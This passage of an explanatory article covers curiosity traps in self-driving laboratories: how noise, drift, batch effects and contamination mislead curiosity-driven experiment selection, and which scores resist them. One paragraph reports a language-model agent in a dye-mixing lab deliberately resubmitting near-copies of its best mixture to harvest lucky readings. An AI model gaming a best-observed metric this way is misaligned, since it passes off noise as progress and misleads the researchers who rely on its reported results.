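# Measurement noise and artifacts as curiosity traps in self-driving laboratories

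## How a self-driving laboratory chooses experiments, and how its measurements go wrong

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments, machines carry out most of them, and the results guide the next choice. Many of these laboratories search for the best material or recipe, but some search for whatever their models cannot yet predict. Noisy or faulty measurements are also hard to predict, so an algorithm of the second kind may get caught in a curiosity trap, an experimental condition it keeps returning to although there is nothing there to discover.

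Unlike older automated laboratories, self-driving laboratories choose their own experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this design to Eve, a 2015 drug-screening robot that used each round of results to pick the compounds for the next. King distinguishes self-driving laboratories, which search a defined experimental space, from "AI scientists", which also form and revise hypotheses. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues) describes digital tools that predict outcomes and propose experiments, connected to hardware that runs them.

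The first self-driving laboratory for materials research is less than a decade old, and such laboratories are now common across chemistry and materials science, according to *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Almost all the laboratories in the review use Bayesian optimisation, described below. The median reported speed-up is sixfold, meaning that the reference strategy, often random sampling, needs six times as many experiments to reach the same performance. Reported speed-ups range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

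### One turn of the loop

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory simple enough to follow step by step. Its task is to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water so that the mixture absorbs light the same way as a given target.

A robot arm picks up a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the liquids, always 250 microlitres in total, into one well of a plastic plate, and mixes them. A plate reader then shines light through the well at three wavelengths and measures the absorbance in units of optical density (OD), a logarithmic scale on which each additional unit means one-tenth as much light gets through. Software compares the three readings with the target and adds the new result to the surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the data gathered so far. A formula then uses the model's predictions to pick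 the next mixture. Each cycle takes about four and a half minutes of handling and 16 seconds of calculation, so a campaign of 48 cycles runs for about four hours without human intervention.

The surrogate model here consists of three Gaussian processes, one for each wavelength. For any mixture, a Gaussian process returns an estimate of the absorbance and a variance, which expresses how far off that estimate may be. Both follow from the assumption that similar recipes give similar results, with the similarity fading smoothly as the volumes grow further apart. Close to a mixture the robot has already measured, the estimate stays near the data and the variance is small. Far from all the data, the estimate falls back towards a general average and the variance is large.

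The model also contains a noise level, which sets how much two readings of the same mixture are expected to differ. The lower the level, the more a single odd reading shifts the estimate. Qin and colleagues kept their software's default setting, which applies one noise level to every mixture.

The acquisition function is the formula that ranks the candidates. The dye laboratory uses a version of expected improvement, which is the amount by which a candidate should beat the best mixture so far, averaged over the range of results the model predicts. A candidate scores well if its estimate is good or its variance is large enough to make a good result plausible. Each campaign began with 12 random mixtures to give the model initial data, and the acquisition function chose the other 36. The laboratory matched two of three targets to within the reader's stated accuracy, after 21 and 34 turns, and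 never matched the third.

Language models have begun to choose experiments too. In three further campaigns, Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 make the choices. It wrote its own analysis code as it went and matched the same targets after 10, 23 and 11 turns. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites an earlier system that connected GPT-5 to a remote-controlled laboratory for six rounds of work on protein synthesis. The paper still finds Bayesian optimisation often preferable when the literature has little on the chemistry and the algorithm must learn mainly from its own new data. Language models and Bayesian optimisation both depend on the readings they get.

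### Choosing to optimise and choosing to learn

The dye laboratory works toward a target set in advance, and it learns about the space of mixtures only as far as that helps it reach the target. Once it finds a promising region it stays there, and by the end of the first campaign nearly all its wells were the same yellow.

Scragg (2026), in *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, argues that optimising a figure of merit, such as the efficiency of a solar cell, works well as process engineering but is a poor way to do science. The surrogate model of an optimising laboratory maps the machine's settings directly to the figure of merit. This combines several separate relationships: how the heater setting affects the actual temperature, how the temperature affects the crystal structure, and how the structure affects performance. The result holds for that machine but extrapolates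 badly. Scragg proposes an "exploration-driven" laboratory that measures basic material properties and deliberately tests conditions far from the optimum, including the boundaries between crystal phases. Such a laboratory would need many more samples, as well as data on the real conditions inside the apparatus, not just its settings.

According to Scragg, most laboratories still optimise, but microscopy has moved further towards exploration. In *Self-Driving Scanning Probe Microscopy*, Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues (2026) describe how work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory moved from maximising a chosen property to looking for unfamiliar behaviour, because a search for a predefined quantity can miss responses that nobody thought to specify. In one of their workflows, a model predicts the spectrum at a spot on the sample from an image of its surroundings, a second model predicts how wrong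 the first will be, and the microscope measures where the predicted error is largest. Other workflows favour results unlike any earlier ones.

A curiosity score is an acquisition function, or part of one, that rewards error, uncertainty, surprise or novelty instead of a desired property. It is not sharply distinct from the scores used in optimisation, since expected improvement also gives some credit for uncertainty. But an optimiser tends to leave an uncertain region once good results there become unlikely, while a laboratory that runs on curiosity alone keeps sampling it for as long as the score stays high. Whether the score falls when it should depends on what the measurements contain.

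### What a reading contains

Cheap and fast measurements tend to be worse ones, and Canty and colleagues note that the quality of the data can greatly change how many experiments a laboratory needs. A simple model separates the ways in which a reading can go wrong:

y = q(x) + b(x, s, e) + ε

Here x is the recipe the algorithm selected, and q(x) is the true value of the measured quantity for a sample made exactly to that recipe. The instrument's state s includes conditions such as whether it is warm or cold and whether it is freshly calibrated. The environment e covers the room, the reagents and anything else the sample has touched. Together, s and e shift the reading by an amount b. The last term, ε, is random error with mean zero and a variance σ²(x) that may depend on the recipe.

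The surrogate model normally receives only x and y. Unless someone records s and e and adds them as inputs, the model can attribute a shift in the readings only to the recipe or to noise.

Even a perfect reading covers only what the instrument measures. The dye laboratory measures absorbance at three wavelengths, and for one target the two methods arrived at mixtures that had nearly the same three absorbances but visibly different colours. This is a limit of the chosen quantity q, not a measurement error. Measurement errors fall into four main kinds.

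**Heteroscedastic noise** is random error whose variance, σ²(x), differs between conditions. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, gives the example of an instrument that becomes noisier at the edges of its range. The manufacturer of the dye laboratory's plate reader likewise allows larger errors at high readings. At 400 nanometres, the limit is 1.5% plus 0.010 OD for readings up to 2 OD, and 3% plus 0.010 OD from there to 3 OD. A pale mixture that reads 1.0 OD may therefore be off by up to 0.025 OD, and a dark one that reads 2.5 OD by up to 0.085 OD. These limits apply to the total error, of which random scatter is only a part. Noise can also vary along a single spectrum. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) gives the example of absorption spectroscopy, where different light sources, filters and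 detectors cover different ranges of wavelength. Laboratories seldom know the noise pattern beforehand because it changes between instruments, batches of material and operating conditions, according to *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026).

**Drift** is a gradual change over time in an instrument's response to the same sample. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *instrumental drift* as a change caused by the instrument and not by the quantity being measured. Over short periods, the usual cause is heat building up inside the device, according to *Drift*, an entry in the handbook of the US standards institute, NIST. If the plate reader's response rose by 0.01 OD an hour, it would read 0.04 OD too high by the end of a four-hour campaign, about four times the average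 mismatch that remained at the end of Qin and colleagues' campaigns. Narasimha and colleagues list thermal drift among the hazards of long microscope runs, along with probe tip wear and sample degradation. Sample degradation is not instrumental drift, because the sample itself has changed, but it may look much the same in the data.

A **batch effect** is a shift shared by all the samples that a laboratory processes together, such as those on one plate, from one day, or made with one lot of reagent. The dye solutions in Qin and colleagues' laboratory consist of three drops of grocery-store food colouring in water, and drops vary in size. If somebody refilled the blue reservoir halfway through a campaign and the new drops were a little larger, every later mixture containing blue would absorb more light than the same recipe had before. The term b would jump at the refill and then stay at its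 new value.

**Contamination** is foreign material in the sample. If a pipette tip touched blue dye and then dipped into the yellow reservoir, every later mixture made from that reservoir would contain a trace of blue. The plate reader would measure these mixtures correctly, but they would not be the mixtures the experiment called for. Fresh tips make this less likely.

### Which errors average out

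Repeating a measurement and taking the mean reduces random error but not systematic error. JCGM defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably between repeats, with an average generally taken as zero, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. The entry *systematic error* in the glossary of IUPAC, the international chemists' union, defines it as the difference between the mean of infinitely many repeats and the true value. By that definition, averaging cannot remove systematic error, though a laboratory that knows its size can subtract it.

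Suppose a mixture has a true absorbance of 1.00, and the reader's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.02 and are on average 0.03 too high. The mean of n independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.02 divided by the square root of n. The mean of 16 readings is therefore typically within about 0.005 of 1.03, and the mean of 100 is typically within about 0.002. Taking more readings reduces the scatter but not the 0.03 error, so it increases confidence in the wrong value.

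Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what changes between repeats. If each plate has its own offset, ten readings of one well all share it, and averaging them does not remove it. Ten fresh samples of the same recipe on ten different plates have ten different offsets, which average out if they are as often high as low. Similarly, a speck of dirt in a single well affects every reading of that well but not the next mixture the robot prepares, while dirt in the reservoir affects both.

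### Curiosity traps and false best results

A curiosity trap is an experimental condition that keeps a high curiosity score although measuring it teaches little or nothing about the system under study. A region where the material changes abruptly is not a trap, because its high initial score falls as new data improve the model. A single bad reading that leads to one follow-up measurement wastes little effort and is not a trap either.

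If the dye laboratory had no target, it might measure wherever its recent predictions had been worst. Its model might be off by 0.30 OD at mixtures where absorbance climbs steeply with the amount of blue, while readings of a very dark mixture scatter by 0.05 OD. The laboratory would rightly measure the steep region first, and a dozen measurements might reduce the error there to 0.01 OD. The dark mixture would then rank first and stay there, because no model can predict scatter and the error would remain about 0.05 OD. Drift can produce a similar result, since the readings keep moving away from a model fitted to earlier ones.

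Narasimha and colleagues report from practice that noisy measurements can mislead a curiosity-driven microscope, because artifacts, features that come from the instrument or the handling rather than the sample, can look like gaps in the model. King writes that one advantage of automating science is that nature, unlike a human opponent, does not try to deceive. Instruments do not either, but a rule that ranks experiments by how badly the model predicted them will still pick out the faulty ones from thousands of sound ones.

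Optimising laboratories have a different problem that is easy to confuse with this one. An optimiser may report a false best result, a recipe that ranks first only because its measurement was wrong in the favourable direction. If a laboratory measures one recipe ten times and keeps the highest value, that value will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth. Adesiji and colleagues, like most others, track progress by the best value observed, which makes false best results more likely. They do this because checking the model's predicted best at every step would double the number of experiments.

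The language-model agent in the dye laboratory deliberately used this effect. After concluding that the remaining mismatch was noise, it repeatedly submitted near-copies of its best mixture so that a lucky reading might land closer to the target. For the third target, it also ran simulations to find the best way to exploit lucky readings, but Qin and colleagues report that this did not reduce the error.

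An optimiser can report a false best result because of a single error that makes a result look better than it is. A curiosity trap requires recurring errors, but their direction doesn't matter, because a reading that is too low is as surprising under the model as one that is too high. Repeating the winning experiment will usually expose a lucky reading, though not a systematic error. In a trap, the algorithm is already repeating the experiment, and the repeats keep the experiment's score high. The optimiser delivers a wrong recipe, while the trapped laboratory spends its budget on one condition and leaves the rest of the space unmeasured.

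## When noise attracts a curiosity score, and when it does not

The case for the curiosity trap is a short argument:

1. The curiosity score of a condition is the model's expected error there.
2. Noise keeps that error high, because no model can predict it.
3. Measuring the condition again therefore does not bring the score down.
4. The algorithm always measures the condition with the highest score, so it stays.

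Most of the argument's force depends on step 1, since many curiosity scores reward something other than error. To see which ones noise can hold up, leave drift and other systematic shifts aside for now, so that a reading of recipe x is the true value q(x) plus a random error with variance σ²(x). The expected squared error of the model's next prediction then has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + v(x) + σ²(x)

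Bias is error that comes from the form of the model, as when a smooth curve is fitted to an abrupt step. The reducible variance v(x) is uncertainty about q(x) from having too little data, and it shrinks as readings accumulate, while the noise variance σ²(x) does not. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) use this split in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* to explain that a curious algorithm should look for large v but observes only the total error, which may be large because of noise or bias instead.

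Step 2 therefore omits error caused by the model's own limits. If a model is too inflexible to fit a sharp phase boundary, its error there stays high even when every reading is perfect, and the algorithm may keep sampling there long after it has learned all that its model can represent.

Step 4 also needs a condition. As with the dark dye mixture, noise traps the algorithm only when the score it produces exceeds the scores everywhere else. Unless the noise is very large, this tends to happen late in a campaign.

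### Two conditions and one hundred readings

Suppose a laboratory can measure only two conditions, and that a reading of one carries no information about the other. Condition A has a reducible variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Condition B has a reducible variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 4. The model is unbiased, its errors follow a normal distribution, and it has the right noise variances. After n readings the reducible variance is

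vₙ = 1 / (1/v + n/σ²)

Ten readings reduce it from 1 to 0.024 at A, but only from 0.25 to 0.154 at B. The table shows how five scores rank the two conditions before any readings and after ten readings of each. The last column gives the number of readings B would receive if the laboratory started over and always measured the condition with the higher score.

| Score | Formula | Start: A | Start: B | After ten: A | After ten: B | B's share of first 100 |
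|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | v + σ² | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 4.15 | 100 |
| Expected Shannon surprise (nats) | ½ ln(2πe(v + σ²)) | 1.53 | 2.14 | 0.77 | 2.13 | 100 |
| Reducible variance | v | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.154 | 93 |
| Learning progress | v² / (v + σ²) | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 77 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 42 |

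Expected squared error ranks B first, by 4.25 to 1.25. Because B's score can never fall below 4 and A's can never rise above 1.25, the laboratory would take all hundred readings on B. Information gain ranks A first, by 0.80 to 0.03 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Under that score, the laboratory would measure A sixteen times before measuring B.

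The laboratory learns something from each of the 93 readings that reducible variance assigns to B, and the score at B falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so these readings are not a trap in the strict sense. But B's noise variance is sixteen times A's, so it takes about sixteen times as many readings to know B as precisely as A. A laboratory that pays for every measurement might reasonably decide that this precision isn't worth the cost. Information gain divides the budget more evenly because, once a condition has a large number of readings n, one more yields about 1/(2n) nats regardless of the noise. With hundreds of conditions instead of two, any of the last three scores would rank the quiet, unexplored ones above B.

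### Scores that count the noise

Prediction error is usually the squared or absolute difference between the reading and the prediction, so it includes any noise in the reading. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured the consequences in a simulation. An agent moves around a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent's model has to learn to predict a cell's pixels from its position.

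When the reward was prediction error, the agent stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps. After 35,000 steps, its model's average error on the learnable patterns was 7.11. A model that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would score 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing. An agent that moved at random reached an average error of 2.35.

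Total predictive variance, v + σ², is the model's forecast of its squared error, and it equals the expected squared error if the model is unbiased and its variances are right. It has the same weakness as squared error. It is also widely used. *CAAL*, a paper on choosing data for atmospheric models, describes sampling where predictive uncertainty is highest as a common baseline in regression (*CAAL*, 2026). Maximising the entropy of the prediction, another standard rule, gives the same ranking for normally distributed predictions, because their entropy rises with total variance.

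The Shannon surprise of a reading y is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or probability density, that the model had given to that reading. The expected surprise is the entropy of the prediction, so noise raises it even when the model describes the noise perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a simple imaginary machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, an agent must choose permanently between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and play, which runs a display of random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows.

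The agent can learn nothing from the display. Yet every strategy that maximises the discounted sum of Shannon surprise (a total in which later rewards count for less) skips the inspection, however slight the discount. If the agent is rewarded for information gain instead, it inspects under every such discount. The agent in this example has no wrong beliefs about the randomness, so giving a laboratory a better noise model would not fix a score that rewards noise.

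### Why a Gaussian process's own uncertainty is different

Many laboratories that explore do not use the model's errors at all. They measure where the reducible variance of a Gaussian process is largest, and here the trap argument meets its most serious objection. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, give the standard formula, which for a single measured property is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

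The function k gives the assumed similarity between two recipes. The vector k(x) lists the similarities between the candidate and the recipes already measured, K holds the similarities among those recipes, and σ² is the noise level. The measured values appear in the formula for the model's estimate of q(x), but not in the formula for its variance.

Two laboratories that measured the same recipes with the same settings would therefore have identical maps of v, even if one had a perfect instrument and the other recorded only noise. Scatter in the readings cannot raise the score, and every new reading lowers it by an amount the laboratory could have calculated in advance. With fixed settings, steps 1 and 2 of the argument both fail, and the objection is correct.

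*Decoupled PFNs* (2026), a paper on neural networks that separate the two kinds of uncertainty, supports using v rather than the total. On five real regression datasets, with the same network design and selection rule, choosing by reducible variance gave consistently better final models than choosing by total predictive variance. The advantage was largest where the noise was substantial and small on smooth, low-noise problems, where the two scores nearly agree.

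But settings seldom stay fixed, and noise can return through them.

**Refitted length scales.** The length scale is the distance over which the model expects results to stay similar. Tang and colleagues, like most users of Gaussian processes, re-estimate it from the data by choosing the settings that make the observed readings most probable. If the assumed noise level is too low for some region, chance differences between neighbouring readings there look like real variation over short distances. A shorter length scale fits these differences better, but it also makes the model's uncertainty, v, rise quickly with distance from each measured point.

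An ordinary Gaussian process uses one set of length scales for the whole space, so this makes the search more scattered everywhere rather than drawing it to the noisy region. Drawing it there requires a more flexible model, such as deep kernel learning. In that method, a neural network converts each input into a few numbers, which a Gaussian process then uses as its inputs. The network's weights depend on the measured values, so the distance between any two inputs does too.

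Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, retrained such a model after every measurement. They replayed a search on recorded data from a ferroelectric film, a material with switchable electric polarisation. When the search measured wherever the model was most uncertain, it covered the image broadly at first and then clustered in one part, although the model never received the coordinates. Pratiush and colleagues say that the unusual behaviour might really be concentrated there, or that the search might have become stuck in part of the network's feature space, and that experimenters cannot cleanly separate the two explanations during an experiment. Neither explanation requires noise, but the result shows that a search based on model uncertainty can cluster when retraining can change which inputs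 the model treats as similar.

Underestimating the noise can make the laboratory leave a condition too early and with far too much confidence, which is the opposite of a trap. If the model assumes a noise variance of 0.25 at condition B, where the true value is 4, then after ten readings it gives a reducible variance v of 0.02, while the real mean squared error of its estimate is 0.33. Overestimating the noise can keep the laboratory at a condition where there is little left to learn. If the model assumes a noise variance of 4 at the quiet condition A, ten readings leave v at 0.29, when the right noise level would have brought it down to 0.02.

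One of the Oak Ridge microscope workflows uses a second model, a learned error predictor, to forecast the first model's error. The predictor learns from observed errors, which include the noise, so its forecast approaches bias² + v + σ² and the trap argument applies again. Even if a laboratory calls this forecast model uncertainty, the objection about Gaussian processes does not apply to it.

An error-based score can still work if something subtracts the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network to predict both the next observation and its noise variance, and use the difference as the reward:

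reward = (y − ŷ)² − η σ̂²

Here ŷ is the prediction, σ̂² the predicted noise variance and η a weight. If η is 1 and the noise estimate is right, the average reward is bias² + v. In simulated mazes where agents could trigger random images, agents with this reward explored widely, while agents rewarded for plain prediction error did not.

Bhaskara and Wang subtract a learned noise floor instead. A second network, called the critic, predicts the error that will remain at each position after training, and the reward is the current error minus that floor. The floor also includes errors that the model lacks the capacity to remove, so subtracting it deals with much of the bias problem too. In the grid world, this reduced the final error to 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent that was given the true noise floor.

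The critic came within 5% of the right floor for the random cells after 400 steps. That was about 1% of the run, but more than eight times the 48 mixtures in a campaign at Qin and colleagues' dye laboratory. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the extra visits correct the estimate. This feedback is useful, but in a laboratory the extra visits are the wasted experiments that the method is supposed to prevent.

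### Surprise measured by a change of belief

Bayesian surprise is the distance between what a model believed before a reading and what it believes afterwards:

Bayesian surprise = D(posterior ‖ prior)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Expected information gain is the average of D over all the readings the model considers possible, so a laboratory can calculate it before measuring. For a normally distributed quantity, it equals ½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

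A reading from a noisy condition may be very improbable and still barely change the model's beliefs, because the model gives it little weight. This is why information gain put A first in the two-condition example. But the low weight comes from the noise variance in the model, and if that variance is wrong, the two scores behave differently.

If the model again assumes a noise variance of 0.25 at B instead of 4, the first reading there will typically fall far outside the range it predicts and change its beliefs a good deal. The average Bayesian surprise is 2.2 nats at B, against 0.80 at A. After ten readings of each, it is still about 0.66 at B, compared with 0.05 at A. A laboratory that returned to wherever the latest reading had changed its beliefs most would stay at B for a long time. Expected information gain, calculated in advance with the same faulty model, is also wrong, but it would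 not keep the laboratory at B. It falls there from 0.35 to 0.04 nats over the ten readings, because the calculation does not use the measured values.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for discoveries in datasets and calculates surprise after each result. The language model GPT-4o proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. The program repeatedly asks the model whether a hypothesis is true, before and after giving it the test results, and turns the counts of "true" answers into a prior and a posterior distribution. A result counts as a surprise only if the model's average belief crosses one half.

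With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. In a study with human experts, about two-thirds of its surprises also surprised them. The program analysed existing data and ran no laboratory experiments. Its formula has no term for measurement noise, so whether a noisy result receives too much weight depends on how well the language model interprets the statistics.

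The choice of distance also matters when a score adds up belief changes over a whole campaign. Viteri and colleagues compare an experiment that reveals four unknown bits at once with a series that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is higher for the single experiment, but the Hellinger and absolute distances give the series a higher total, because under these measures several small changes can add up to more than one large one. Although the example involves no noise, a laboratory that replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a more convenient distance could favour many small updates that amount to less knowledge.

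### Novelty of outcome

Some searches look for results unlike any earlier ones, whether or not the model predicted them. A standard score is the average distance from a result to its k nearest neighbours in the archive of past results:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(f(x), yᵢ)

Here f(x) is the outcome of recipe x, and the sum runs over the k most similar archived readings yᵢ. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that novelty has the same basic weakness as surprise, because noisy regions reliably produce both.

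How long noise keeps producing novel results depends on how many values each result contains. If each result is a single number, repeated readings soon fill the range in which they scatter, so the next one will lie close to an earlier one and no longer seem novel. If each result is a spectrum with d channels, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, two spectra of the same spot are typically σ√(2d) apart. With 200 channels and a σ of 0.05, that distance is 1. Taking a hundred more spectra will not noticeably reduce the distance from a new spectrum to its nearest predecessor, because random points in so many dimensions are rarely close together.

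Bhaskara and Wang tested random network distillation in their grid world. In this method, one network learns to imitate a second, fixed network, and poor imitation marks an input as unfamiliar. When the input was the agent's position, the final error was 2.22, slightly better than with random movement. When the input was the 200 pixels, the error was 6.84, almost as bad as with rewarding prediction error. The position corresponds to a laboratory's recipe and the pixels to its raw result, so the novelty score was safe only when it was computed from the equivalent of the recipe.

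BEACON, the method of Tang and colleagues, looks for novel results without counting the noise. Its score is

α(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(g(x), μ(xᵢ))

The archive now holds the model's smoothed estimates μ(xᵢ) for the recipes already measured, rather than the raw readings. Because the result of an experiment is unknown before it is run, BEACON randomly draws one complete function g that is plausible given the data, and scores each candidate x by the predicted result g(x). The draw varies with the reducible variance and excludes measurement noise. If the model has already estimated a noisy condition precisely, g(x) is nearly the same in every draw and close to that condition's own entry in the archive, so the condition scores low.

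Tang and colleagues tested how much the smoothing contributes. They used a mathematical test function with four inputs, gave the search 50 starting points, and divided the range of outcomes into 50 intervals. At all four noise levels, BEACON reached more intervals than a version that kept raw readings in the archive, and the gap widened as the noise grew.

In the other tests, the method usually started from 20 random points and chose 80 to 300 more, which is close to the number of experiments a real laboratory can run. On three databases of metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals used to store and separate gases, it reached every interval of the properties of interest. On a synthetic problem with two outputs and many rare outcomes, it covered nearly 80% of the outcome space, while the competing methods covered less than about 40%.

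BEACON's protection against noise depends on its surrogate model. The smoothing that lets a Gaussian process ignore noise may also remove a real, sharp change, causing the method to miss rare behaviour. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no such method can reliably find a small, abrupt region if the nearby data contain no sign of it.

Pratiush and colleagues adapted BEACON for microscopes in 2026. Their model predicts a single number from a small patch of an image, for example the area of the loop traced when an electric field switches the material back and forth. For each candidate the program draws a value ŷ(x) from the predicted distribution and calculates

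α(x) = (1/k) Σ |ŷ(x) − yⱼ|

The sum runs over the k nearest responses in an "elite set", the top fraction of measurements by a criterion the user sets. These responses are the measured values yⱼ rather than smoothed estimates, which removes half of the original protection. Tang and colleagues' comparison suggests that this reduces coverage when readings are noisy. A falsely high reading can also enter the elite set and distort later distances. The draw ŷ(x) still comes from the reducible variance, and noise can look new for only a limited time because each measurement is a single number.

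In 300 steps on the recorded ferroelectric data, the microscope version covered the range of responses faster than methods based on expected improvement or maximum uncertainty, and it spread its measurements across the image. In a live run of 100 steps on a mixture of nanoparticles, it sampled a wider variety of structures than the other two methods. Broad sampling is good evidence that it did not get stuck, but does not show that the extra responses were real features of the sample.

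### The noisy television and learning progress

The trap first became known in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn from rewards. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace it to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. Such an agent could be trapped by anything unpredictable, so Schmidhuber suggested rewarding it when its errors decrease over time. The trap is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after the image of an agent stuck in front of a screen full of static.

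A method introduced in 2017 was designed to keep agents from getting stuck on the noisy television by ignoring everything they could not influence. The next year, Yuri Burda and colleagues gave a simulated agent a remote control that let it influence the screen, and the method failed. A self-driving laboratory is like the agent with the remote control, because when it chooses an experimental condition, it also chooses the amount of noise.

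Schmidhuber's remedy, now called learning progress, is a difference between two errors. The simplest version takes the model's error on a new observation, updates the model with that observation, and measures the error on it again:

progress = error before update − error after update

In Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, this version did not fail completely, as plain prediction error did, but it scored 2.94, worse than random movement at 2.35. They note that random movement is a strong competitor on an open grid. They attribute the weak result to the use of a single observation, which makes the second error a very unsteady estimate of the noise floor.

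The two-condition example suggests a further reason, which is that measuring a model's progress on the data it has just learned from rewards memorising noise. A model fits a reading better after learning from it, even if the reading was pure noise. After ten readings of each condition, the average decrease in squared error on the same reading is 0.30 at B and 0.05 at A. The real improvement, measured on a fresh reading, would be 0.006 at B and 0.002 at A.

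Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, present a version called learning progress monitoring that avoids this. A first network predicts the next observation. A second network learns from a queue of past errors and predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made in the same situation. The reward is

r = E[log MSE of previous model] − log MSE of current model

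MSE is the mean squared error across the parts of the observation, such as the pixels of an image. The program calculates the current model's error before the new observation enters the training data, so memorising that observation cannot raise the reward. The logarithm makes the difference depend on the ratio of the errors. Over the first ten readings in the two-condition example, the logarithm of the expected squared error falls by 1.52 at A and by 0.02 at B.

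Hou and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of the reward is at least a constant times the information gain. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and equally large everywhere, and that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error. Under a further technical condition, this idealised reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The bound guarantees a large reward when the information gain is large, but it does not rule out a large reward when the gain is small. The assumption of equal noise everywhere also fails in the laboratories most at risk.

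The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In a test with handwritten digits, one image was always followed by itself and another by a random digit. With the proposed method, the reward for both kinds of sequence fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and gave the random sequences higher rewards for part of that time. A method that rewards dissimilarity to remembered observations gave them higher rewards throughout the test.

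In a simulated maze with 2,176 positions, an agent using learning progress monitoring visited 1,434 when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when one of the agent's actions brought up random photographs. Learning progress monitoring had the best coverage in both cases. Without noise, the dissimilarity method covered slightly more of the maze.

A test with a simulated car in a valley shows the downside more clearly. Coverage is the percentage of position and speed combinations that the agent reached, averaged over five runs.

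| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Dissimilarity to remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on what the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress monitoring the least, but four of its six competitors outperformed it without noise. Its lead over model disagreement, an estimate of reducible variance, is also small compared with the spread between runs. On three Atari games, each tested with and without added noise, learning progress monitoring came first in four of six comparisons. One competitor that came first on Space Invaders without noise scored zero with noise.

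A laboratory that can make only a few, expensive measurements cannot use the procedure unchanged. The reward is zero until the queue of past errors is full, which takes 100 entries in the maze and 128 in the Atari games, so a campaign in the dye laboratory would end before the first reward. Each maze run took 50,000 steps, which would last more than five months at the dye laboratory's pace of nearly five minutes a mixture. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, the method needed 20 million steps. Hou and colleagues rightly present this as fast, since an earlier method needed 50 million.

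The method needs this many steps because it recognises noise by failing to improve its predictions. The second network needs enough errors from similar situations to estimate what the old model would have done, and the first has to change enough between updates for the difference to be distinguishable from the scatter. Ten readings of a condition are too few to make either estimate reliable.

A laboratory can still judge progress on readings that the model has not yet used. It can also calculate expected progress from a Gaussian process, without any record of past errors, as v²/(v + σ²), where v is the reducible variance and σ² is the noise variance at each candidate condition. If the noise variance is wrong, the predicted progress will be wrong too.

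## A microscope drawn to its noisiest spectra

The most direct test of the trap on laboratory data comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning*, added noise to part of a recorded microscope dataset and let several algorithms choose which spots to measure. The curiosity-driven algorithm chose more and more of the noisy spots and ended with a worse model than random choice did.

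### From a vibrating probe to a hysteresis loop

A piezoelectric material changes shape under a voltage. One volt stretches a typical one, barium titanate, by less than a tenth of a nanometre. A piezoresponse force microscope detects such movements by pressing a sharp conducting tip against the surface and applying an alternating voltage. The surface vibrates and moves the flexible arm that holds the tip (the cantilever), and the microscope measures this motion with a laser beam reflected off the cantilever.

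A ferroelectric material has an electric polarisation that a strong enough voltage can reverse. Regions with the same polarisation are called domains, and the boundaries between them are called domain walls. Under an alternating voltage, the surface vibrates in step with the voltage where the polarisation points one way and in the opposite phase where it points the other way, so a scan maps the domains.

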